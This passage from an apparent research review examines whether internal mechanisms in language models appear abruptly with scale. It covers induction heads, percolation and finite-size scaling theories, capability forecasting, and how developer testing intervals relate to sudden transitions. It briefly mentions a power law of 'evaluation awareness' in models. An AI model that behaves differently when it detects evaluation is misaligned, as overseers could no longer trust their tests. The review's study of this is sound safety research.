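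An earlier version of Pythia had a worse flaw. The learning rate fell to 10% of its highest value by the end of training in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but to zero in the two largest. The recipe therefore changed between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, just where a reader of the outlier literature might expect a threshold. Three of the smaller models also used batches twice as large as the rest. Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole suite to remove these differences and found that their own results did not change significantly. Studies from early 2023 may have used the earlier version.

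Some problems remained after that. The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* reports evidence that the second suite's 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on the original text instead of the deduplicated text it was supposed to use. A researcher repeated the start of its training on both versions, and the results were consistently, though very slightly, closer to the released model with the original text. The same test on a 70-million-parameter model pointed to the right text. The post calls this evidence convincing but not conclusive.

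The post also reports corrupt files for the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model. Some contain the same nearly finished model at every checkpoint, so a mechanism would seem to be present from the first training step. Others are copies of the deduplicated model's checkpoints. EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, was repairing the files when the post appeared.

Even within Pythia, a model's size depends on which parameters are counted. The model names give the total, including the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The tables make up almost three quarters of the smallest model but only about 4% of the largest. The step from the 70-million-parameter model to the 160-million one is 0.36 orders of magnitude by total count, but 0.65 without the tables. A transition that fills this gap would be almost twice as wide by the count without the tables, which Biderman and colleagues recommend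 for most analyses.

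## Where real thresholds come from and how to test for one

Some mechanisms have real thresholds, so a jump can remain after every check on scores, tools, seeds and training data. The clearest example comes from the transformer architecture.

### Why an induction head needs two layers

Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. The circuit that predicts "Lovelace" works in three steps:

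1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Lovelace" looks one position back and records in the shared channel that the preceding token was "Ada".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ada" compares the current token with these records and finds a match at "Lovelace".
3. The induction head attends to that position and raises the logit of the token it finds there, "Lovelace".

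All heads in a layer read the shared channel before any of them adds to it. An induction head therefore can't use what another head writes in the same layer, so the standard circuit needs at least two layers. Widening a one-layer model or training it longer doesn't remove this limit. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025), a one-layer attention-only model can learn which tokens tend to follow which, and which earlier tokens make a pair more likely, but heads can build on each other's output only in models with at least two layers.

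Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training, with one run each. In all models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion in the smallest models). The models became much better at using earlier text in the same window. The researchers' measure of this ability, the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models never went through this change.

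One-layer and deeper models differ in many ways, so Olsson and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. They let each head mix the key at position j with the one before it:

new key at j = a · (key at j) + (1 − a) · (key at j − 1),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. This gives the head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. With this change, one-layer models did go through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier. The threshold moved when the researchers supplied the missing ingredient, which is strong evidence that they had identified its cause.

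This threshold is in depth and training time, not in a large parameter count. At the width used for the small models, a two-layer attention-only model has about 4.7 million parameters and forms induction heads, while a one-layer model with an MLP of the usual width has about 7.1 million and doesn't (both counts exclude the token tables). Above two layers, size made little difference. Every model in the main series, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, went through the change and ended with about the same score.

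The evidence for abruptness is better in the small models, which the researchers saved about every 50 million tokens. They saved the large models only when the number of training steps doubled. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so the change in the large models could have been much faster than the window suggests. The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement also comes mainly from small models, where removing the heads greatly reduced it. In large models, other circuits that combine heads may form at the same time.

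A depth requirement could still look like a threshold at billions of parameters. For example, a mechanism might need 30 layers because each of its 30 steps uses the result of the one before. It could first appear at 13 billion parameters in the series that Olsson and colleagues studied, where the 2.7-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and the 13-billion one has 40. In Pythia, it could appear at 2.8 billion, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and the 2.8-billion one has 32. If depth is the cause, the threshold should be at the same number of layers in both families. The minimum number of layers that Zhao and colleagues found for long addition may be a requirement of this kind.

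### Skills that join into one cluster

Other theories attribute thresholds to the way pieces of knowledge connect. They borrow from percolation theory, which studies how clusters form in a network as the number of links grows. Take a very large number of skills and link pairs of them at random. If the average skill has fewer than one link, all clusters stay tiny. Above one link per skill, a single giant cluster contains a share S of all skills, given by

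S = 1 − e^(−cS),

where c is the average number of links per skill.

| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the giant cluster |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 80% |
| 3.0 | 94% |

The cluster starts to form at a definite point, so this is a real phase transition. But S climbs from 10% at 1.05 links per skill to 90% at 2.56, a width of 0.39 orders of magnitude. A real phase transition can therefore be gradual for a forecaster who wants to predict the effect of 50% more links, a step of 0.18 orders of magnitude.

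*A Percolation Model of Emergence* tests this idea on transformers that learn an artificial language. The language has entities such as "man" and properties such as "tall", and each entity can take only the properties of its own class. An entity and a property are linked if they occur together in training. If "man" and "lawyer" both occur with "walk", and "man" also occurs with "tall", a path connects "lawyer" to "tall", so a model could infer that lawyers can be tall without having seen an example.

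With |E| entities and |K| properties, the giant cluster appears at about √(|E||K|) links. For 100 entities and 400 properties, that is 200 links out of 40,000 possible pairs. The theory therefore predicts that quadrupling the number of properties doubles the training needed. The point at which the models began to generalise to unseen pairs moved as predicted. For a second task, unscrambling sentences, the onset scaled with the number of properties to the power 1.5 instead of 0.5, so four times as many properties would require eight times as much training. The paper does not explain this difference.

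These experiments varied the data and the training time, not the size of the model, so they support a threshold in the amount of data. After the onset, performance on the properties rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, rather than jumping to its final level.

A similar theory does predict a step in ability as model size increases. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, assume that the number of concepts a model can learn is proportional to its number of parameters. Concepts give rise to skills, and two skills become linked once enough different pairs of their concepts occur together in the training texts. They also assume that a model that has seen skill A combined with B, and B with C, can combine A with C. Once a giant cluster of linked skills forms, the model can suddenly combine most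 pairs of skills. Advanced skills need more links and require the model to have acquired simpler skills first, so their clusters form later. Performance on a task that mixes simple and advanced skills can therefore improve in several steps, with plateaus between them.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that links carry over, which real models may not satisfy. Someone who can write a sonnet about chemistry and explain chemistry in French can't necessarily write a French sonnet. The threshold in model size also depends on the training recipe. Nayak and Varshney divide each model's compute optimally between parameters and data, so larger models see more text, and the additional text supplies the new links. In a series like Pythia, where every model sees the same amount of text, this cause of a threshold would be largely absent.

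Small changes in the assumptions can also remove the sharp transition. These theories go back to Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), which represents language as a random network of skills and pieces of text. Nayak and Varshney say that emergence, as that paper defines it, is slow and involves no phase transition. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) adds a model of the learning process and derives a threshold in the number of training texts per skill.

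### A theory of copy heads

The theory closest to an actual mechanism concerns the copying step at the start of the induction circuit. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a single attention head that has to output the preceding token at every position. They calculated which of two competing attention patterns is more probable after training on P sequences. Attending equally to all positions requires no large weights, so the preference for small weights favours it, but attending only to the preceding position fits the data better.

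With little data, uniform attention is more probable than the copy pattern. At about 300 sequences in the example, the most probable solution jumps from uniform attention to the copy pattern. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition. Percolation is a second-order transition, which starts at a definite point but grows continuously from there. Networks trained in the ordinary way switched patterns at the predicted amount of data, and their loss dropped abruptly.

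Whether copying appears suddenly or gradually depends on the design of the attention head. Standard attention uses softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to one, and with it copying appears in a jump. When Lavie and colleagues replaced softmax with a simple rescaling, called linear attention, the head first learned to attend uniformly, in a second-order transition, and then shifted smoothly towards copying.

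This theory is some of the best support for real abruptness, because it derives the jump instead of fitting a curve to it. But it assumes an infinitely wide model, so it has no model size to vary and predicts no threshold in parameter count. Each value of P also stands for a separate network trained to completion, so the theory doesn't predict when a head forms within one run. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* provides related evidence about training time. In it, small transformers first used single-token frequencies in the context, then switched rapidly to a better solution. The theory covers only one layer, one head and an artificial task, and a full induction circuit may behave differently.

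### How physicists recognise a transition

Physicists have a test that can separate a true transition from a merely steep curve. It relies on the fact that transitions are perfectly sharp only in infinitely large systems. A pot of water contains so many molecules that boiling looks sharp, but in a simulation of a few hundred molecules the change is spread over a range of temperatures. Physicists therefore compare systems of different sizes and check whether the change keeps getting sharper. This method is called finite-size scaling. Near a transition, it predicts that

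A_s(x) = F((x − x_c) · s^(1/ν)),

where:

- x is the control variable, which the experimenter changes, such as temperature;
- s is the size of the system, such as its length;
- A_s(x) is the measured quantity in a system of size s;
- x_c is the critical value of x, where the transition occurs in an infinite system;
- ν (the Greek letter nu) is a positive constant that sets how fast the transition sharpens;
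- F is one smooth curve that applies to all sizes.

Since F is the same for all sizes, the range of x over which A changes shrinks in proportion to s^(−1/ν). If ν is 1, doubling the system halves this range. In a smooth crossover, the range eventually stops shrinking. The invented numbers below show the difference.

| System size s | Width of a true transition (ν = 1) | Width of a smooth crossover |
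|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 800 | 0.025 | 0.15 |

Measurements of the smallest system alone can't distinguish the two cases, however precise they are. The formula also predicts that the curves for all sizes cross at one point, because the expression inside F is zero at x = x_c for every s. Many quantities carry an additional factor that depends on s, so physicists look for the crossing in ratios where that factor cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes the same idea in its definition of a candidate for emergence, which has a smooth curve at every finite size and a sharp change only in the limit.

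### The test applied to grokking

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to small transformers that add two numbers modulo a prime p. Nanda and colleagues had found hidden progress before a jump in this kind of task. The system size is p, which sets how many different numbers the network has to handle. The control variable is the fraction f of the p² possible pairs used in training. The network and its training settings stay the same throughout.

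To measure the internal change, they looked at the network's activations on pairs it hadn't trained on. They divided the variation along the five strongest directions by the variation along all the others, then took the logarithm. The result is high when the activations are organised around a few directions. They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions. A follow-up used six primes up to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions around the suspected transition, bringing the total to 9,800 training runs for addition alone.

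The change became sharper as the prime p grew. When a suitable ratio was plotted against the training fraction for different primes, the curves crossed near 0.39 in the main experiment and 0.42 in the follow-up, where the crossings were also closer together. Nanda and colleagues' network learned to generalise from only 30% of the pairs, so the critical fraction probably depends on the network and its training.

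The most decisive check concerned differences between training runs. Near a transition, runs with different seeds vary most, so the variance across seeds has a peak. In a true transition the peak grows without limit as the system grows, and in a crossover it levels off. Bi and colleagues fitted two curves to the height of the peak:

- diverging: height = a · p^b;
- saturating: height = a · (1 − e^(−bp)).

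They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises additional constants:

AIC = n · ln(SS/n) + 2k.

Here n is the number of data points, SS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of fitted constants. A lower value is better. Both curves have two constants, so the penalties cancel and the difference is n times the logarithm of the ratio of their summed squared errors. The diverging curve's value was lower by 11.4 in the main experiment and by 16.8 in the follow-up. If the follow-up had one data point for each of its six primes, the saturating curve's summed squared error was about 16 times that of the diverging curve.

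That is strong evidence against this particular saturating curve, but AIC only ranks the curves being compared. The saturating formula can never rise faster than in proportion to p. AIC could therefore also have favoured the diverging curve if the peak first accelerated and then levelled off at much larger primes. The tested primes cover less than one order of magnitude, so this remains possible. Bi and colleagues describe their test as a comparison with a simple alternative, not with every possible crossover.

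They also couldn't determine whether the transition is first-order. One statistic pointed to a jump at the two largest primes, but the runs near the transition didn't split into two clusters, as they should if two states coexist there.

A different approach, taken from physics, gives some further support. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied grokking by placing a network's neurons in a line, with strongly connected ones close together. They then merged neighbours into pairs, in a single step, and estimated how this changes the connection strengths. The constants they derived this way agreed with direct measurements to within 1 to 10%. But they used only one prime and one network width, so the experiment can't show whether the transition sharpens with size. They also warn that a collection of training runs is not a physical system in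 equilibrium, and that terms such as temperature are only effective descriptions here.

### When model size is the control variable

The test needs two separate quantities, one to plot on the horizontal axis and a system size, s, that differs from curve to curve. In the claim "mechanism M appears at N parameters", model size is already on the horizontal axis, so a series of models of different sizes gives only one curve and leaves no quantity to serve as s. Adding models of intermediate sizes would show how steep that curve is, but not whether the curves keep getting steeper as s increases.

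Researchers could instead use model size as s and training tokens as x to test whether a mechanism forms more abruptly in larger models, but that is a claim about training time. Bi and colleagues also object to using width, depth or parameter count as the system size, because changing them produces a different kind of model, not a larger version of the same one. In physics, a larger block of iron is still iron, but a deeper transformer can run algorithms that a shallower one can't.

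A closer equivalent would keep model size on the horizontal axis and use the size of the task as s. For example, researchers could train small transformers to store and combine 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 facts, with many model sizes and seeds for each number of facts. Larger tasks will usually need larger models, so the curves would shift to the right. Plotting them against parameters per fact might remove most of that shift. If the transition kept narrowing as the task grew, and the curves crossed at one point, that would be evidence for a real threshold in model size. If the width levelled off, the change would be a crossover, however steep it looked for any one task.

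This design could also help rule out scoring as the cause of a transition. Under the power law for token loss described earlier, all-or-nothing scoring of longer answers shifts the accuracy curve without narrowing it, so a transition that narrows as answers get longer needs another explanation.

Such tests take too much compute to run on anything but small models for now, since five task sizes, ten model sizes and 50 seeds would require 2,500 training runs. Zhao and colleagues ran experiments close to this design, but kept the lengths of the training problems fixed for each task. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, which could mean a smooth crossover or a sharp transition blurred by the small size of the task. Repeating the experiment with longer and shorter problems could distinguish the two.

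## Predicting where a mechanism will appear

A threshold can hold in every model tested so far and still be of little use for predicting the next one. A claim is useful for forecasting if it changes what one should expect of a model that no one has yet trained or examined, and if results from that model could show the claim to be wrong. "Qwen-3 models have many planning features from 4 billion parameters upward" only describes existing models. "A 30-billion-parameter model with the same recipe will choose 'an' correctly at least 90% of the time, and switching off its planning features will halve that share" is a forecast. "The mechanism will emerge at sufficient scale" is untestable, because a model without the mechanism can always be called too small.

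### How much warning a developer gets

Suppose each new model is about 3.2 times the size of the last, or half an order of magnitude larger. A transition that spans 1.3 orders of magnitude in model size will then include two or three models in which the mechanism is partly formed. A transition that spans 0.2 orders of magnitude will include one such model in 40% of cases and none in the rest. The table shows the strength of a mechanism whose growth follows a logistic curve and which is half formed at 18 billion parameters.

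| Parameters | Width 1.3 | Width 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1% | 0% |
| 3.2B | 7% | 0% |
| 10B | 30% | 0.4% |
| 32B | 70% | 99.6% |
| 100B | 93% | 100% |

In the first case, a developer who has reached 10 billion parameters has clear evidence that the mechanism is growing. In the second, the mechanism is probably too weak to detect at that size, but it will be almost complete in the next model.

An error in the predicted location also causes a larger error in the predicted strength when the transition is narrow. If the halfway point is really at 45 billion parameters, the strength at 32 billion is 38% instead of 70% in the first case, and 4% instead of almost 100% in the second. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the width and the location, but most published methods are designed to estimate only one of them.

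### Moving the threshold into smaller models

The hardest case is a task on which every existing model is still guessing, because there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, created a trend by finetuning, which here means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Finetuned models start to beat guessing at a higher pre-training loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more finetuning data they get, the earlier the improvement starts. Snell and colleagues described the score as

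score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope of the improvement, and E is the loss at which improvement starts. They let E depend on the number of finetuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

After fitting the constants, they reduced D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the forecast for models without finetuning.

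They tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open model family, using checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model to predict when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models started to improve. The prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true point on all four benchmarks. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. For MMLU, it still worked using only models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to improve. The figure was 3.9 times less for GSM8K and about two times less for the other two benchmarks.

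These are short distances. If a developer increases training tokens in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so 4.3 times the compute is enough to train a model about 2.1 times as large. One step in the warning example makes the model 3.2 times as large, which takes ten times the compute. The method also predicts where improvement starts and is not designed to predict how steep it will be.

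Snell and colleagues made one forecast beyond existing models. All three LLaMA 2 models they used scored below 0.2% on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They predicted that improvement would start at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in loss, because the predicted point was only 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion model but would take a model more than four times as large to reach. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats, which they count as a success, could more than double the predicted size.

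They also do not know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might bring out something the small model already has, or it might speed up a change that larger models go through in pre-training. The forecast would be evidence about mechanisms in the small model only in the first case.

### Treating public models as one series

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the shortage of model sizes by pooling 77 public models from 21 families. They summarised each model's results on standard benchmarks with three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation. They then predicted the score on a harder task with a logistic curve:

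score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β · S + α))),

where β · S is a weighted sum of the three numbers and α is a constant. Model families differ in how much compute they need to reach a given S, but one curve serves them all.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and tested them on 30 stronger models. Scores followed smooth curves on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The fits could often predict where scores would rise, using only models that did slightly better than guessing. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions matched the new results well.

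This is impressive evidence that the rise is smooth, but it is not a forecast for an untrained model, because the three numbers for Llama 3.1 405B come from its own benchmark results. A forecaster could predict them in advance only by extending a trend within one model family, which usually has only a few members. When Ruan and colleagues used training compute in place of the three numbers, their predictions across families were much worse.

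The study also shows how quickly a parameter threshold can go out of date. So many of the weaker models were close to perfect on the two arithmetic tasks that the researchers had to cut the compute limit to a quarter to make the test hard enough. Four years earlier, GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters scored 8% on three-digit addition.

### Counting rare successes

A small model that scores zero may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured such rates by sampling answers to each question until one or two were correct. If r correct answers take K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The paper allowed up to 100,000 attempts, enough to detect rates near 0.001%.

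Researchers trained models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Their curve has the form e^(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters, and follows from the power law for token loss described earlier. They predicted the larger model's 5.99% success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a relative error of 0.05%. This is their best-known result and the most accurate of four predictions. The other three had relative errors of 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%, and a simpler fit to the average of all questions had errors of 9 to 21%.

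The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest. It still failed at least 94% of the time on every task, so the test shows that slow growth near zero is predictable but does not cover the steep part of the curve. The method cannot be used for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide small improvements.

On five of eight other tasks, success grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues could fit these curves afterwards but did not predict them. They suggest that a model may contain several circuits for the same task, and that a circuit that is weak in small models can overtake the others in larger ones. In the invented example below, two circuits have success rates of e^(−4.6 N^(−0.3)) and e^(−13.8/N), with N in billions of parameters, and the model uses the better one.

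| Parameters | Slow route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 3B | 4% | 1% |
| 10B | 10% | 25% |
| 30B | 19% | 63% |

A forecaster who has tested models of up to 3 billion parameters sees only the slow route and predicts 19% at 30 billion, but the model reaches 63%. Measuring both routes inside the two small models would have revealed the problem, because the fast route grows 10,000-fold between them. This is probably the best argument for including mechanisms in forecasts, but Hu and colleagues inferred their circuits from the shape of the curves without looking for them inside the models.

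### How often such predictions fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how task performance relates to loss. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit the usual formula, a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, performance fell as models improved, went up and down, showed no clear trend, was too noisy to fit, or rose in an S-shape.

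That figure counts an S-shaped rise as a failure, although Ruan and colleagues predicted rises of that shape successfully, so it shouldn't be read as the share of tasks that can be predicted. More seriously, trends changed between studies. On CommonsenseQA, one of the benchmarks Snell and colleagues used, performance went up and down as loss fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in architecture, prompts and the number of answer choices. On one question-answering task, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training corpora seemed to give better results.

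Two papers from 2026 extend the predictions but do not remove this problem. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit matched the predicted curve for a combined benchmark score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that also uses the losses on individual tokens. Its mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of the usual logistic curves. The first result is for a combined score and the second is an average over tasks, so a sudden change on one task may not show up in either.

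Reviews from the same year agree that the reliability of predictions depends heavily on the setting. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that predictions are much less reliable outside controlled experiments and that post-training can shift performance with no change in pre-training compute. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss is a good guide to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the architecture or tokenizer changes. Most developers improve the data for each new model, so they cannot count on this relationship.

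All of these methods predict behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

### Forecasts of a mechanism

There appears to be no published case in which researchers predicted the model size at which an internal mechanism would appear and then checked the prediction on a larger model. Chaudhary and colleagues proposed using their power law of evaluation awareness this way but did not test it on a larger model. The early planning features in Qwen-3 might have supported a forecast for the 14-billion-parameter model, but Hanna and Ameisen already had that model's results when they analysed the features.

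*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) comes closest to predicting the model size at which a mechanism will appear. It measured how interpretable a series of small models was and extended the trends to a model with 8 billion parameters. It predicted the larger model's loss to within 0.11 nats. For the interpretability measures, it reports only that the predictions stayed within the possible range, which is a weak test. The developers had also built the mechanism, a module of human-readable concepts, into every model, so the paper did not test whether its appearance could be predicted.

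Researchers have had more success predicting when a mechanism forms during training. They can partly predict this from the training recipe alone. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found that the timing of induction heads depends on batch size, the length of the training texts and how often pairs of tokens repeat. However, two models with the same recipe would get the same forecast, so the recipe cannot explain differences between seeds.

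Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds and used an early part of the induction circuit, the previous-token head, to predict when each model would be able to copy repeated text. The head formed a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, and the order in which the models formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they began copying (a rank correlation of 0.977). The training loss gave the same order but only 50 steps of warning. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new runs. The forecast interval contained the time copying appeared in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

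In some of the study's runs, induction was blocked, for example because the training text contained no repetition. The rule at first raised no false alarms in these runs. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the preceding token is useful in itself, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. Requiring early signs of copying as well as the head removed the false alarms. The interval of 975 steps between the warning and copying also did not stay fixed, and halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. The ratio between the two steps stayed roughly constant, with copying appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came.

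Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, used a similar ratio, 1.241, on larger models. Dong fitted it to five Pythia models and then predicted when induction would form in six others, one larger than any used for the fit. All six predictions were within 25% of the true time, with a median error of 5%. But five of those six models were versions of the same suite trained on deduplicated text, and Howe found that induction appears at about the same token count in every Pythia model examined, so guessing that count might have worked nearly as well. The result for OLMo 1B, where the same ratio was 1.244, is more informative because that model came from another developer.

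Developers can't use either study to predict which model size to worry about, because each forecast starts from a measurement of the model in question. An early sign could give warning across sizes only if it appeared in smaller models than the mechanism does. Previous-token heads are useless for this in Pythia because Trott found them at every size tested. Dong observed a possible size threshold but did not predict it. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters never learned to infer labels from examples in the prompt, while the one with 160 million did.

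Even a good method could not predict with certainty whether a mechanism will appear in a particular large model. Baherwani et al. and Zhao et al. both found that the random seed can determine whether a model of a given size succeeds. A forecast should therefore be a probability, and checking such probabilities takes many forecasts.

### How far apart developers test their models

If no one can predict the model size at which a mechanism will appear, safety depends on testing models often enough to catch it while it is partly formed. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy set a three-month interval between evaluations and a "6x scaling buffer", a margin for growth in compute, according to text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026). If tokens rise in proportion to parameters, six times the compute gives a model about 2.4 times as large, an increase of 0.39 orders of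 magnitude. This margin relies on change being fairly gradual. A transition spanning 1.3 orders of magnitude in model size would give warning signs well before the buffer ran out, while one spanning 0.2 could begin and end inside it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, centres on risk reports and their external review.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to levels of capability. The accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, called for more frequent testing because OpenAI could now improve models without major new training runs. Tests spaced by model size or pre-training compute would miss those improvements. At the "High" level, safeguards must be in place before deployment, so testing the finished model is enough even if the ability appeared suddenly. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must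 also be in place during development, so testing only the finished model is too late. That rule needs either tests during training or a forecast, as does the European proposal that developers estimate when future systems will exceed a risk tier.

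## What evidence each claim needs

Developers who space out their tests and regulators who ask for forecasts both rely on claims about mechanisms, but interpretability has no agreed standard of evidence for such claims. Barez and colleagues note that different methods use incompatible measures even for the same behaviour, and that researchers often report results on carefully selected examples. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines that would have every claim list the parts of the model involved, the interventions and the numerical outcomes. This work covers interpretability in general. The standard below, for claims about model size, is this reference's own synthesis, and each requirement addresses a way earlier claims have failed.

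| Claim | Least evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| This model has the mechanism and that one lacks it | The same causal intervention in both, a positive control that works in both, and a baseline from random parts | A more sensitive test finds it in the second model, or the test also finds it in a network with random weights |
| In one family, it is absent below a certain size and present above | All of the above at every size, with about ten runs on each side of the threshold | A smaller model has it, or a larger one lacks it |
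| The change is abrupt | Several runs at sizes spaced more closely than the claimed width, and at least two scores, one of them continuous | The width could be larger than the step to be forecast, or the jump depends on the score or cut-off |
| Size is the cause | Matched data, training length and recipe, results plotted on more than one axis, and deliberate changes of recipe | The threshold moves when the recipe changes, or small models gain the mechanism with more training |
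| It will hold for larger models or other families | A prediction recorded before anyone measures the held-out model, and replication in a second family | The prediction fails, or the second family has a different threshold or none |

Ten runs is a compromise, since ten failures still allow a success rate of up to 26%.

Some claims don't need all the evidence in the rows above them. A developer who keeps the same recipe can forecast the next model without knowing whether size is the cause, and a forecast about a gradual mechanism doesn't need evidence of abruptness. But every claim in the table requires a way to tell a model that has the mechanism from one that lacks it.

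### Telling presence from absence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a claim should match the kind of evidence behind it. In their example, if changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses requests, the activations influence refusal on the prompts tested. That doesn't show that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, or that it works the same way on new kinds of prompts. A probe is even weaker evidence. If it succeeds in a large model and fails in a small one, that supports only a claim about what researchers can read from the two models. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) adds that a part can matter to a behaviour and carry readable information without having the role that researchers assign to it, so they need to test the role separately with matched interventions.

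Using the same number of labelled examples for every model can also create a false trend. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits a formula in which how close a probe comes to its best possible accuracy depends on D√N, where D is the number of labelled examples and N is the number of parameters. By this formula, a probe in a 1-billion-parameter model needs ten times as many examples as one in a 100-billion-parameter model to get equally close. With 500 examples for each, the property could look much clearer in the larger model even if both probes would be equally accurate with enough data. A positive control at every size would reveal this, because the probe for the familiar property would also do worse in the small model.

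The opposite mistake is to find a mechanism where there is none. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, where a simple probe on the activations predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and testing whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. In a size series, each model needs its own randomised copy, because a network's width may affect the probe's accuracy even when the weights are random. A partly trained checkpoint is often a stricter comparison, since it has already learned simple patterns such as word frequencies.

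*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten interpretability papers. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, and none tested whether those assumptions could be false, although three made a partial check. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so these figures don't estimate how common the problem is. They ask researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. For a comparison across model sizes, the assumption most worth testing is that the intervention disables the mechanism as completely in one model as in the other.

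### Testing whether size is the cause

Matching the models in a series removes the differences that researchers know about. To test whether size explains the threshold, researchers can also train models of the same size with different recipes and check whether the mechanism appears in some but not others. Ahmadian and colleagues did this for outlier features, and with the right recipe the supposed threshold disappeared. The best choices to vary are those that changed along with size in the original family, such as training length or number format.

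Researchers can do some of this without training new models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, three sets of public models that include runs differing only in their seeds. It uses two DataDecide families, one trained on the text collection C4 and the other on Dolma. A threshold that appears at the same size in both families is less likely to depend on the training text, and one that also appears in Pythia has passed a first replication.

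### A step or a smooth curve?

To compare a step with a smooth curve, researchers fit both to the same results. A step has three constants: the level before the jump, the level after it, and the model size at which the jump occurs. A logistic curve with a free floor and ceiling has a fourth constant, its steepness.

Researchers can compare a step and a smooth curve by held-out error. They leave out one model size, fit both shapes to the others, predict the missing score, and repeat this for every size. The sizes in the middle of the climb decide the result, because both shapes predict nearly the same scores at the flat ends. Suppose scores climb from 0 to 1 and the left-out model scores 0.45. A step predicts 0 or 1, so its squared error is at least 0.20, while a curve that predicts 0.50 has a squared error of 0.0025.

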